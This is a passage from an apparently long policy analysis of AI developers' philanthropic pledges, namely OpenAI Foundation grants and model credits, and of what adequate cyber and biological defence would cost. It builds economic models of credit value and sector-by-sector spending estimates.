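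Nearly all of this wealth depends on the value of one company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) used the lower figure, $130 billion, in January. By September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, put the stake at close to $200 billion. Some of the difference may come from whether an estimate includes the share rights. If OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation's equity would lose about $14 billion.

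The Foundation also needs cash to pay grants, and a rise in OpenAI's valuation does not provide it. The Foundation could raise cash by selling shares, for example. A stock market listing would make selling easier, and Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026 without settling on a date.

### What the state agreements require

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring and let it go ahead on conditions. California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these:

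- The Foundation appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of stock.
- The directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide matters of safety and security. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
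- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.

The Foundation does not seem to be bound to any rate of spending. The California agreement requires it to carry out its charitable purpose, but sets no minimum for grants and does not mention the $25 billion the Foundation has pledged. Not For Private Gain reviewed both states' conditions point by point and listed no spending requirement in either.

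Federal tax law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. If the rule did apply, 5% of the Foundation's $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion a year, enough to fulfil its $25 billion pledge in three years. The Foundation planned to spend $1 billion in its first year of large grants, or about 0.6% of the $167 billion.

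Not For Private Gain calls this pace slow, especially since OpenAI's leaders expect artificial general intelligence soon. The criticism is fair given the law's purpose, but a new organisation would struggle to find $8 billion worth of good grants in a year. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and even $1 billion is about 24 times what it gave in 2025.

### From $25 billion to $130 million

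The $25 billion is for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", the Foundation's name for preparing society for the risks of AI. The Foundation has promised the money for "the years ahead", but has not set a timetable or said how it will divide the money between the two causes. The pledge is weak because nobody could say in any given year that the Foundation had missed it.

The next-largest figure is firmer. In March 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. He listed four uses: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. This money is separate from the company's own $1 billion in subsidised access, but some of it also counts towards the $25 billion, so adding those two Foundation figures would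 count that part twice.

The Foundation appears to have met this target early, at least in grants approved. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), says that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures for awards and payments under its largest offer of model credits.

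Only part of the $1 billion is for resilience. In June, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. He described four areas of work, and only the first two are clearly outside defence.

**Biological resilience** aims to prevent engineered pandemics. The Foundation prefers defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and systems that clean indoor air, because nobody can know in advance which one an attacker would choose. It also wants to detect new outbreaks sooner and make dangerous materials harder to obtain.

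**Cyber resilience** would help important organisations that cannot afford to protect themselves, such as small water utilities. Taylor's March plan did not list this area among the programme's first priorities. The Foundation had added it by June, so its cyber grants may well be at an earlier stage than the others.

**Model safety** covers independent testing of AI models and research on keeping them under human control. This work could prevent a lot of harm, but it does not count as outside defence, and neither do the AI Safety Fund's tests of models.

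The fourth area is **young people** and will begin with independent research on how AI affects their relationships, learning and development. The results may help schools and families, but the research does not defend systems against attack or populations against disease.

Zaremba did not say how much each area would receive. An equal split would give biological and cyber resilience about $65 million between them, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

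He promised to name the recipients "soon". At the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed his June essay as the latest news on resilience, although it had newer announcements about health data and farming. No list of resilience grants seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The grants may still exist, since charities often sign agreements well before they announce them.

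Tax filings should eventually settle the question for American recipients, because a charity has to list any US organisation to which it gives more than $5,000. But OpenAI signed its 2024 return in November 2025, and the press reported the 2025 figures in December 2026. On that schedule, grants made in 2026 may not become public until late 2027.

### What the rest of the money is for

The Foundation has said much more about its other grants. In 2025 it gave about $41 million. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that $40.5 million of this went to 208 community nonprofits for purposes such as training young people in technology and supporting veterans' mental health. The Foundation could therefore have given at most roughly half a million dollars to outside defence that year.

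In April 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced its first $100 million for life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described more than $125 million for scientific datasets that any researcher can use. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named 163 local nonprofits that would share $50 million. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership to help cities use AI in public services.

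Some of these projects could help with defence indirectly, but only grants whose stated purpose is protection should count. Better data on how diseases spread might be useful in a pandemic, for instance. But almost any spending on health or education makes a society somewhat more resilient, and a definition that included all of it would be too broad to distinguish giving for defence from other giving.

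The same test excludes the $350 million that Anthropic pledged in June 2026 for economic research and fellowships. The money is the company's own, but research on how AI changes employment does not secure computer systems such as a hospital's.

The Foundation's 2026 grants mentioned here, including the $130 million for resilience and the entire Rockefeller partnership, total less than half of the $1 billion it has approved. Its jobs programme will account for some of the rest, and resilience may also have received more since June.

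### Is the Foundation's money OpenAI's contribution?

The best reason to count this money is that largely the same people run both organisations. In its September review, Not For Private Gain found that every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board that month. The Foundation's wealth also comes from selling AI models, and the company must lend it staff and technology. A water utility that receives a grant also has little reason to care which of the two paid it.

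The Foundation can also pay for things the company would otherwise have funded. In June it became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be supporting the same nonprofit with company money. If OpenAI would have done so too, the Foundation's grant saved the company money and added nothing to the total given. But leaving such a grant out of the count would make OpenAI look less generous than its rivals only because its foundation paid instead of the company.

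The Foundation's stake in OpenAI is better understood as the nonprofit's share of something it already controlled than as a gift from the company. The nonprofit had controlled OpenAI from the beginning, and California's agreement depended on the restructuring being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* describes OpenAI as having "agreed to make its nonprofit arm very rich", which makes the arrangement sound more generous than it was.

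A gift from the Foundation also costs different people than a gift from the company. Suppose the Foundation sells $100 million of its shares and gives the cash to hospitals. The company still has the same amount of money, and its other investors still own the same share of it. If the company gives the hospitals $100 million in cash instead, all its owners bear the cost, including about $26 million for the Foundation, which has a 26% stake. Only the company's gift is evidence that a developer will give up profit to protect outsiders.

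The Foundation must use its assets for charity, but its choice of cause is voluntary. When it spends $10 million on cyber defence, the alternative is usually another good cause, such as Alzheimer's research, rather than a larger profit for OpenAI.

These objections seem stronger for predicting what developers will give voluntarily, but they matter much less for measuring how much money defenders have, because a grant buys the same equipment whoever pays for it. The comparison with need should therefore show separate totals for money from companies and money from foundations and individuals whose wealth comes from those companies.

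| Source of support for outside defence | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Cash or in-kind support from a developer | Company total |
| Grants from a charitable arm that the developer finances, such as Google.org | Company total |
| Grants from a foundation that owns part of a developer | Separate total |
| Gifts that founders or employees make from their own wealth | Separate total |
| Money a developer adds to match its employees' gifts | Company total |
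| Staff and models that OpenAI must give its Foundation free of charge | Neither, because the state agreements require them |

Google's support for university cybersecurity clinics, for example, belongs in the company total whether the money comes from a business division or from Google.org. A founder's personal gift to a hospital's security team belongs in the separate total. The same founder's gift to a university's economics department belongs in neither total.

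A foundation's grant should count toward the separate total only after the foundation has assigned it to a recipient for outside defence. The $25 billion pledge therefore adds nothing yet. The resilience grants add nothing to a cautious estimate, because the Foundation has not named a recipient or a purpose for any of them. A generous estimate could include the full $130 million by assuming that the Foundation completed every grant it was finalising in June and that all of them were for biological or cyber defence.

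## What is a dollar of model credits worth to a defender?

A dollar of model credits usually costs the developer much less than a dollar, and is probably worth less than a dollar in cash to most defenders who receive it. This matters most for OpenAI's $1 billion, which The Next Web called "the size of the gesture rather than the size of the benefit".

### Four measures of one gift

Suppose a water utility receives $50,000 in credits and uses all of them. There are at least four reasonable ways to value the gift, and each measures something different. The amounts below are invented.

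| Measure | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| List price | How much use of its models did the developer offer, at its standard prices? | $50,000 |
| Serving cost | What did the developer spend? | $15,000 |
| Cash equivalent | What is the most the utility would have paid for the same help? | $20,000 |
| Security gained | How much harm did the gift prevent? | $40,000 a year |

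The last row assumes that the utility used the credits to find and fix a flaw that had a 2% chance each year of causing a $2 million shutdown. The utility might still have refused to pay $40,000 for the help, because it did not yet know about the flaw and because its customers would have suffered much of the harm.

The cash equivalent of credits is a poor guide to their public benefit. A large bank might value $50,000 in credits at the full $50,000, even if they only replace a service it would have bought anyway. A poor town might be willing to pay almost nothing for the same credits because it has little money, even though one repair could protect thousands of people.

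### The formulas

Let F be the face value of a pledge, u the share that recipients use, c the cost of serving the credits as a share of list price, and w the most that recipients would pay, also as a share of list price. Then:

- Cost to the developer = F × u × c
- Cash-equivalent value to the recipients = F × u × w

If F = $1 billion, u = 0.5, c = 0.3 and w = 0.4, the developer spends $150 million and the recipients get help they value at $200 million. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates of what OpenAI's pledge will achieve.

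In this case credits are a better gift than cash. The same $150 million given as cash would have been worth $50 million less to the recipients. Credits have this advantage whenever w is larger than c. If c were 0.6 instead, the developer would spend $300 million to provide $200 million of value, and a cash gift of $250 million would leave both sides better off.

The next table keeps F at $1 billion and w at 0.4, and varies the other two.

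| Share used (u) | Cost if c = 0.15 | Cost if c = 0.3 | Cost if c = 0.6 | Value to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $15 million | $30 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| 0.5 | $75 million | $150 million | $300 million | $200 million |
| 0.9 | $135 million | $270 million | $540 million | $360 million |

A pledge of $1 billion in model credits could cost the developer between $15 million and $540 million. Unused credits cost the developer almost nothing, so it takes little financial risk by pledging more than small organisations can use.

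A discount needs one more term, because the recipient pays something. If p is the share of list price that the recipient pays, the cost to the developer is F × u × (c − p) and the value to the recipient is F × u × (w − p), where F is now the list price of everything on offer. OpenAI charges government bodies half price for its Daybreak Blue models. Suppose an agency uses $100,000 worth and pays $50,000. If c is 0.3, OpenAI spends $30,000 on serving the agency and comes out $20,000 ahead. If c is 0.6, it loses $10,000. The agency still benefits if it values the service at more than half price, but the developer may have given up nothing. (If the agency would have paid full price, the discount costs OpenAI the whole $50,000.)

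### What it costs to serve a dollar of credits

Developers do not seem to publish c for their cyber models. The best evidence is gross margin, the share of revenue that remains after the direct costs of serving customers. If customers pay list price, c is one minus the gross margin.

Company-wide figures suggest that c is around 0.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* gives OpenAI's gross margin as 39% in early 2026, which implies a c of 0.61. A Chinese news report by 龙, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, puts the cost of revenue at $3.5 billion and attributes it mainly to running the models. The research group Epoch AI reports a 40% margin for Anthropic in 2025, which implies a c of 0.6.

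These averages are probably too high for credits, because they include subscriptions, which give heavy users far more than they pay for. Fireside Alpha (2026), a newsletter, summarised a discussion by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the economics of AI. Its analysts estimated that a $200 Anthropic plan provides about $8,000 of use at API prices, the rates businesses pay when their own software calls a model, and that OpenAI's coding plan provides about $12,000. Developers normally price credits at API rates, and the analysts put Anthropic's gross margin on API sales at 85% or more, so c would be at most 0.15.

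A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, reached a similar answer from hardware costs. It estimated margins of 83–89% for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which puts c between 0.11 and 0.17. The estimate depends on guesses about the models' sizes.

SemiAnalysis has also published a less extreme figure. According to the economist Brad DeLong's reconstruction of the firm's argument in *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. That would have cut c from about 0.62 to less than 0.3.

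Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing provide a rough check. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue. That spending includes computing for other purposes, such as training new models, so the cost of serving customers must have been lower on average. In the third quarter the ratio rose to about 58 cents. Sacra, which researches private companies, warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

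A c of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable middle value, with 0.15 and 0.6 as plausible extremes. But c has changed quickly. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's margin in 2024 at −94%. If that was a gross margin, a dollar of credits cost the company about $1.94 to serve that year.

Scarcity can raise the cost again. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss partly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than its long-term supply. If a developer has to rent expensive computers to serve a water utility, the gift costs more than the average margin implies. If it has no spare computers, every credit it gives away displaces a sale, and the cost approaches the full list price. Spare capacity at night lowers the cost of credits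 used then.

OpenAI's $1 billion also includes training and technical support. Engineers' time does not get cheaper the way a model's output does, so c is probably much closer to 1 for training and support.

### What makes credits worth more or less

There is no comparable evidence for w. Nobody seems to have asked recipients of these programmes how much cash they would accept in place of their credits. A developer could find out cheaply by offering a sample of them a choice between the two.

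Access to a restricted model can raise w above 1. When Anthropic first gave selected organisations Mythos Preview, others could not buy it, and some might have paid more than the list price. This access becomes less valuable once the developer sells the model more widely or rivals release comparable models.

Expert help can also make credits more valuable. To a utility without a programmer, $10,000 of credits and a week with an engineer may well be worth more than $50,000 of credits alone.

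The lack of staff, however, lowers w. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) says of Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security that "credits are not maintainers". If nobody has time to check what a scan finds, w may be close to zero.

A grant's terms also affect what its credits are worth. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) allow recipients to use a grant only for the approved project. Recipients may not transfer, exchange or sell their credits, or redeem them for cash, and they must pay any tax due on the grant. A university team that finishes early therefore cannot pass its remaining credits to a hospital that needs them. The terms set no expiry date, which is better for recipients than OpenAI's six-month target for using its $1 billion. The 2023 terms may not apply to the newer programmes.

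A ban on resale is sensible when the credits unlock models with dangerous abilities, because a buyer could otherwise avoid the identity checks. But the developer could let vetted defenders transfer credits to each other, which would preserve the checks and help unused credits reach someone who wants them.

#### Dependence on one supplier

Free credits can also lead to costs later. Staff learn one company's tools, and the utility connects its alerts and records to them. When the credits run out, the utility has to pay, switch or stop. A utility that used $50,000 of credits in six months would need $100,000 a year to continue at list price, or $50,000 a year at the government discount. OpenAI has promised that discount until the end of 2028.

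The developer can also raise its prices, retire the model or withdraw access. If thousands of utilities use the same model, they may all miss the same flaws, and an outage at the developer would affect them all at once.

A utility can accept a one-off review of its code with little risk, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the credits expire. Continuous monitoring is riskier because the protection stops when the service does. Recipients can reduce this risk by keeping their findings, patches and test results in formats that other tools can read, and by finding out before they start what the service will cost once the credits expire.

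### What falling prices do to a dollar pledge

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens when it announced up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing in April 2026. By July its successor, Mythos 5, cost $50 per million, according to a price chart in PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). If participants spent it all on output, the same $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens at the April price and 2 trillion, or two and a half times as many, at the July price.

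When a model's price falls, the same credits buy more work, which helps a defender with plenty of code left to check. A small utility, however, may need only one scan. In late July, OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. After such a cut, a scan that used to cost $50,000 would cost $10,000. A utility with $50,000 in credits might have no use for the remaining $40,000. The recorded share of credits used would fall from 100% to 20%, although the utility had received the same protection. The gift would also have saved the utility only $10,000, because it could have bought the scan itself at that price.

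A price cut can lower or raise the developer's cost of keeping a pledge. Each task costs less to serve if the model has become more efficient, but if the company cut the price only to compete, c (the developer's cost per dollar of credits) rises. For example, if c is 0.3 and the price falls by 80% while the cost of serving stays the same, c becomes 1.5, so each dollar of credits costs the developer $1.50.

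Epoch AI estimates that, over longer periods, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even the slowest rate, if steady, would cut the cost by two-thirds in six months. A developer therefore saves money by delaying the work, but the delay leaves the defender exposed for longer.

But total spending may not fall. Axios reported that companies were spending more on AI even as prices fell, because they were using much more of it. Defenders may also need the newest model to keep up with attackers, rather than a cheaper one that matches last year's performance. PitchBook adds that the price of a token is almost no guide to the cost of a task, because an AI agent may work through many steps and fail several times before it succeeds. For a defender, the number of systems checked and repaired is a more useful measure than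 dollars or tokens.

### How others value gifts in kind

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting standards for US companies and nonprofits, requires charities to record donated goods at fair value, roughly the price the goods would bring in an ordinary sale. They record donated services only in limited cases, such as when the work needs specialist skills that the charity would otherwise have had to buy.

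Under disclosure rules the Board added in 2020, a nonprofit must show gifts in kind on a separate line from cash and explain, for each type, how it valued the gifts, whether it used or sold them, and what restrictions the donor imposed. These rules would cover credits that a software foundation receives, but not a developer's press release. Town governments follow separate accounting standards.

Fair value is hard to apply to credits because nobody can legally resell them. A charity would probably value them at the developer's own price for similar service, but it would have to choose between the API, government and subscription prices.

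Charities that distribute medicines have argued over the same choice for years. In 2011, Forbes reported that some American charities valued deworming pills at more than $10 each, when buyers abroad could get a generic version for about two cents. The higher value made the charities look larger and more efficient, because they appeared to spend nearly all their income on aid. In 2018, California's attorney general ordered three charities to stop making what he called deceptive claims. He alleged that they had used US prices for medicines they were not allowed to distribute in the United States. The charities contested the orders.

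In its guidelines on medicine donations, the World Health Organization bases the declared value on the wholesale price of a generic equivalent in the receiving country or, failing that, on the world market. It also generally asks for at least a year of remaining shelf life on arrival, so that recipients have time to use the medicine. The equivalent for credits would be to value them at the lowest price at which the defender could buy a service that does the same job, and to allow enough time to train staff before the credits expire. A volunteer who wants occasional help with reading code could perhaps use a $200 subscription, so valuing that help at $8,000 would repeat the charities' mistake. A $200 plan would not replace a restricted model or a large automated scan, so the API price is fairer for those.

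Studies of foreign aid have measured how much value a gift loses when its use is restricted. Aid is "tied" when the recipient must spend it on goods from the donor's country. Catrinus Jepma's *The Tying of Aid* (1991), a study for the OECD, found that tying typically raised the cost of goods and services by 15–30%, so a tied dollar bought what 77 to 87 cents would have bought on the open market. The loss was larger for food. A later OECD study found that shipping food from the donor country cost about 50% more than buying it locally, which made a dollar of tied food aid worth about 67 cents.

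These figures are useful for defenders who would have bought AI tools anyway and lose only the choice of supplier. They are probably too high for a small utility that would rather have had a part-time technician, because the tied-aid studies compare prices for goods the recipient needs. The worked example allows for this further loss by assuming 40 cents on the dollar.

### Are credits just marketing?

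One fair criticism of credits is that they bring developers future customers. The Next Web observed that OpenAI's pledge "installs OpenAI's models" in the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. It also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares at the time. OpenAI's 2023 grant terms also let it use recipients' names and projects in promotional material.

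A gift can help the donor and still protect the recipient. The drug company Merck has given away ivermectin to treat river blindness since 1987. This has been very good for its reputation, but the people who kept their sight benefited no less. Similarly, a utility that uses free credits to fix a weakness in its controls is safer whether OpenAI acted from generosity or hoped for a contract.

The commercial benefit matters when judging how much the donor sacrificed. If the $150 million in the example brings in $100 million of later profit, the developer has sacrificed only $50 million, while the defenders' benefit is still $200 million before any later costs of dependence. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat face value as a measure of sacrifice. It counts against the gift itself only when marketing changes what defenders receive, for example if a town needs an engineer but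 the developer offers it more credits because they are more likely to lead to a sale.

### A short disclosure standard

Developers could make their pledges comparable by publishing the following every quarter:

1. **The form of the gift.** Separate totals for cash, credits, discounts and staff time, counting only the part of a discounted bill that the recipient does not pay.
2. **The price used.** The model, its list price on a stated date, and the lowest price that an ordinary customer would pay for a service that does the same job.
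3. **The stage reached.** The amounts pledged, awarded, paid and used, along with any credits that expired.
4. **The cost of serving it.** A range for c would be enough if the exact figure is commercially sensitive.
5. **The recipients.** The number and value of awards by type and size of organisation, with large companies listed separately from organisations that could not have paid.
6. **The terms.** The expiry date, any limits on transfer, the developer's publicity rights, and the price after the gift ends.
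7. **The results.** The number of flaws found, confirmed and fixed, and the hours that the recipients' own staff spent on the work.

OpenAI's $1 billion announcement covers only part of this list. For example, it does not give separate amounts for subsidised access and staff support. The application form for the credits lists no price or expiry date.

Developers are most likely to resist disclosing the cost figure, since rivals could learn something about their margins from it. An outside auditor could check it in confidence and publish only the total. Anthropic has already put a cost on another kind of giving, its donation matching programme. Rijo reports that the company's amended filing includes $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for the programme in a single quarter.

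## How much would adequate defence cost?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of the cost of the extra defence that AI makes necessary. Estimates for parts of the wider problem range from about $75 million for urgent repairs at American rural hospitals to $10 billion a year for biodefence. Most of this money would be worth spending even if AI models could not find software flaws.

### Losses, spending and the gap

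People often confuse three quantities. Losses are what attacks cost their victims. Security spending is what organisations pay for protection, whether or not it works. The cost that AI adds is the extra spending needed for adequate defence because attackers use AI. The gap that AI has created is this added cost minus what defenders already spend on the new threat.

Suppose a city needed $1 million a year for adequate security before AI and needs $1.4 million now. It spends $700,000, including $100,000 in response to AI. Its funding gap is $700,000, but AI accounts for only $300,000 of that, which is the $400,000 increase in need minus the $100,000 the city already spends in response. The city was already underspending by the other $400,000 before AI.

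Real budgets are harder to divide because AI mostly makes old weaknesses more dangerous. Britain's cyber agency expects attackers to use AI more to scale up existing methods than to find new flaws (Burrows, 2026, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*). Hackers who recently warmed the refrigerators in French supermarkets exploited old internet-connected equipment with default passwords, without using AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2026), a report by Congress's audit office, describes an unskilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices with weak passwords.

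Changing a default password was always worthwhile. AI makes waiting riskier, so it seems fair to attribute to AI the extra cost of doing such work sooner, but not the cost of the work itself.

### Adding up costs by sector

The most direct way to estimate need is to price the work at a typical organisation and multiply by the number of organisations.

#### Water systems

The American Water Works Association's *Beyond the Replacement Era* (2026) estimates that US drinking water systems need $2.1–2.4 trillion over 25 years. That total leaves out cybersecurity because nobody has compiled national costs for it. As an illustration, the association uses the average federal cyber grant to water systems, which was $150,000. Giving that amount to 10,000 utilities would cost $1.5 billion, and giving it to 50,000 would cost $7.5 billion.

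The association, which represents utilities, thinks these figures are probably only a fraction of the need. An average award shows what a programme gave rather than what the recipient needed. $150,000 may be far too much for a village with one computer-controlled pump.

New York state officials estimated that complying with new cybersecurity rules for water systems would cost up to $150,000 a year for a system serving 3,300 to 50,000 people and up to $5 million a year for a larger one, according to The Record's *New York unveils new cyber regulations, $2.5 million grant program*. The state has 281 publicly owned systems in the smaller group and 37 in the larger, so together they would spend at most about $227 million a year. The state's $2.5 million grant fund would cover about 1% of that. New York has since approved the rules, which take effect in 2027, according to The Record's *New York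 cyber regulations for water organizations to take effect in 2027*.

The same ceilings give a rough upper limit for the whole country. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, about 9,400 systems serve more than 3,300 people, and a federal assessment in 2024 examined 1,062 that serve at least 50,000. If those 1,062 each spent $5 million a year and the rest $150,000, the total would be about $6.6 billion a year. The true cost should be much lower, because few systems would reach the ceiling, many already pay for some of this work, and New York exempts systems whose controls aren't connected to other networks.

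Some repairs cost very little. The Environmental Protection Agency says that better security at a water plant often takes new procedures rather than expensive equipment. It helped utilities remove 350 vulnerabilities in 2025. A technician might need only a day to close an opening like those behind the July 2026 water attacks. But monitoring a network around the clock means paying several people. Much of the disagreement about cost is over whether such repairs are adequate or constant monitoring is needed.

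#### Hospitals

Microsoft's *TSI Rural Hospital Cybersecurity Landscape Report 2025* (2025) warns that a ransomware attack could be a tipping point for a rural hospital already short of money. Jones reported in The Register that Microsoft estimates basic protection would cost $30,000 to $40,000 per hospital, or $70–75 million for all 2,100 or so. That total includes $40–45 million for the roughly 1,000 hospitals that are independent. Basic protection includes a second proof of identity at login and separate accounts for administrators.

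Microsoft sells products that do this work, but if it were trying to exaggerate the problem, it would probably have picked a bigger number. The estimate's main weakness is that it covers only the most urgent repairs, which Digital Health Insights describes as a one-time cost. A hospital must keep paying for security after that.

The US health department's estimate for the wider health sector is more than 100 times as large. It expected proposed new rules on health data to cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion a year after that (BenefitsPRO, 2025). Those figures include costs for insurers and for contractors such as lawyers and accountants, as well as hospitals. It is also unclear when anyone would have to spend the money, as the department has moved its target date for final action on the rules from May 2026 to July 2027 (McDermott, 2026).

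Neither estimate isolates the effect of AI. Both mainly price precautions that security specialists recommended long before the current models.

#### State and local government

The available figures for state and local governments are budget requests. The federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program provided about $1 billion over four years. In September 2025, five technology industry groups asked Congress for $4.5 billion over two years, according to StateScoop's *Industry groups ask Congress to expand state and local cyber grant funding*. In June 2026, associations of state and local governments asked the Senate for $300 million for one more year, which StateScoop reported was in line with the programme's past average.

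The programme requires states to direct 80% of the money to local services. If 80% of $300 million were divided equally among the country's roughly 90,000 local governments, each would get about $2,700. The industry groups' request would provide each with about $20,000 per year.

Neither request was based on a costed list of work. The industry groups represent companies that could sell governments much of what the grants would buy. The governments asked for about what they had received before, so their figure has no visible allowance for AI, even though they made the request after models had begun to find large numbers of flaws.

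### Working back from losses

Economists can also start from expected losses and ask how much it is worth paying to avoid them. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model in 2002, and Fontana (2025) explains its logic. In this model, an organisation chooses the level of spending that maximises the expected losses avoided minus the amount spent.

Let v be the chance of a breach without further security, L the loss if one happens, and z the amount spent. Spending reduces the chance of a breach to S(z). The net benefit is then:

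[v − S(z)] × L − z

Each dollar prevents less harm than the one before, so the organisation should stop when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 paper by the model's creators, restates their best-known result. For two broad classes of S, the best z is never more than about 37% of the expected loss (vL/e, where e is about 2.718).

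A simple case shows where the 37% comes from. Suppose each extra dollar removes the same fraction, a, of the remaining risk, so that S(z) = v × e^(−az). Let k = a × vL, which is the expected loss that the first dollar prevents. If k is at least 1, the best spending is ln(k)/a. As a share of the expected loss, vL, that is ln(k)/k, which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when k equals e.

Now suppose AI adds $10 billion a year to expected losses. The rule justifies at most about $3.7 billion a year in new defence, and often less:

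| Loss prevented by the first dollar (k) | Best spending | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $0 | $10 billion |
| $2.72 | $3.7 billion | $3.7 billion |
| $5.00 | $3.2 billion | $2 billion |
| $20.00 | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The 37% is therefore a ceiling, not a recommended budget. The best amount to spend is low both when security barely works and when a little of it is enough. Some loss always remains, so adequate defence in this model does not mean stopping every attack.

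The example treats the added loss as a separate risk with its own defences. If AI instead makes an existing risk larger, the extra spending needed is the best level of spending after the change minus the best level before it. Suppose expected losses rise from $20 billion to $30 billion, and that before the rise the first dollar spent on security prevented exactly one dollar of loss, so no spending was worthwhile. In the simple case above, the best level of spending rises from zero to about $8.1 billion. This is less than 37% of the new total loss, but more than twice the $3.7 billion found by taking 37% of the added $10 billion.

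#### Objections to the 37% rule

Mathematicians have disputed how generally the ceiling applies. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) credits Baryshnikov with a proof that it holds very widely. But Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that somewhat different assumptions about S can justify spending half of the expected loss, or nearly all of it.

A more practical objection is that Gordon and Loeb treat the threat as given. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and rewards, and finds that a defender may sensibly spend as much as the entire potential loss. This matters for AI because cheaper attacks change what attackers choose to do.

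The original model also leaves out harm to other people. A later version by Gordon and colleagues includes it, which raises the spending ceiling by at most 37% of that harm. If a water utility expects losses of $1 million for itself and $4 million for its customers, the ceiling rises from about $370,000 to about $1.8 million, so a utility that counts only its own losses would spend far too little.

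The model's inputs are probably its biggest problem. Maryland Smith Research (2026) lists extreme uncertainty about the chance of a breach and the difficulty of quantifying catastrophic losses among the obstacles to using the model. Many loss figures also come from companies that sell security. *Cybersecurity’s Economics Are Broken. Automation Alone Won’t Fix It* (Hughes, 2026), written by the head of IBM's cybersecurity services business, contrasts attack tools that cost about $2,000 to build with an average UK data breach that costs $4.53 million. That average covers only organisations that suffered a breach, so it doesn't show how likely a breach is. For an organisation with a 1% chance of a breach, the expected loss would be $45,300 and the model's ceiling on spending would be about $16,700.

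Global loss figures can be even less useful. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion in 2025. At 37%, that would justify up to $3.9 trillion of security spending, about 18 times the $213 billion that Gartner, another research firm, expected organisations to spend that year. An inflated loss figure seems likelier than underspending to explain most of the difference, though organisations may well spend too little.

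### Programmes that already have a price

Costed programmes avoid the need to guess at losses, because someone has drawn up a list of work and estimated what it would take.

In 2022, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF proposed a ten-part plan to secure open-source software that would have cost about $150 million over two years. It included code audits, training and an emergency response team. The plan predates the surge in AI-generated reports, so it gives little indication of the cost of handling them.

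Anthropic's published counts allow a rough estimate of the cost of reviewing and fixing software flaws found by AI. By November 2026 the company had nearly 33,000 candidate flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. At two to eight hours each and an assumed $100 an hour, reviewing them would cost about $7–26 million. If every candidate proved real and took another 40 hours to fix, test and release, the repairs would add about $132 million, for up to about $158 million in total. Many candidates will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates, but other companies' models are finding flaws too. This is the clearest case of a cost that AI has created, or at least brought forward by many years.

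#### Safer programming languages

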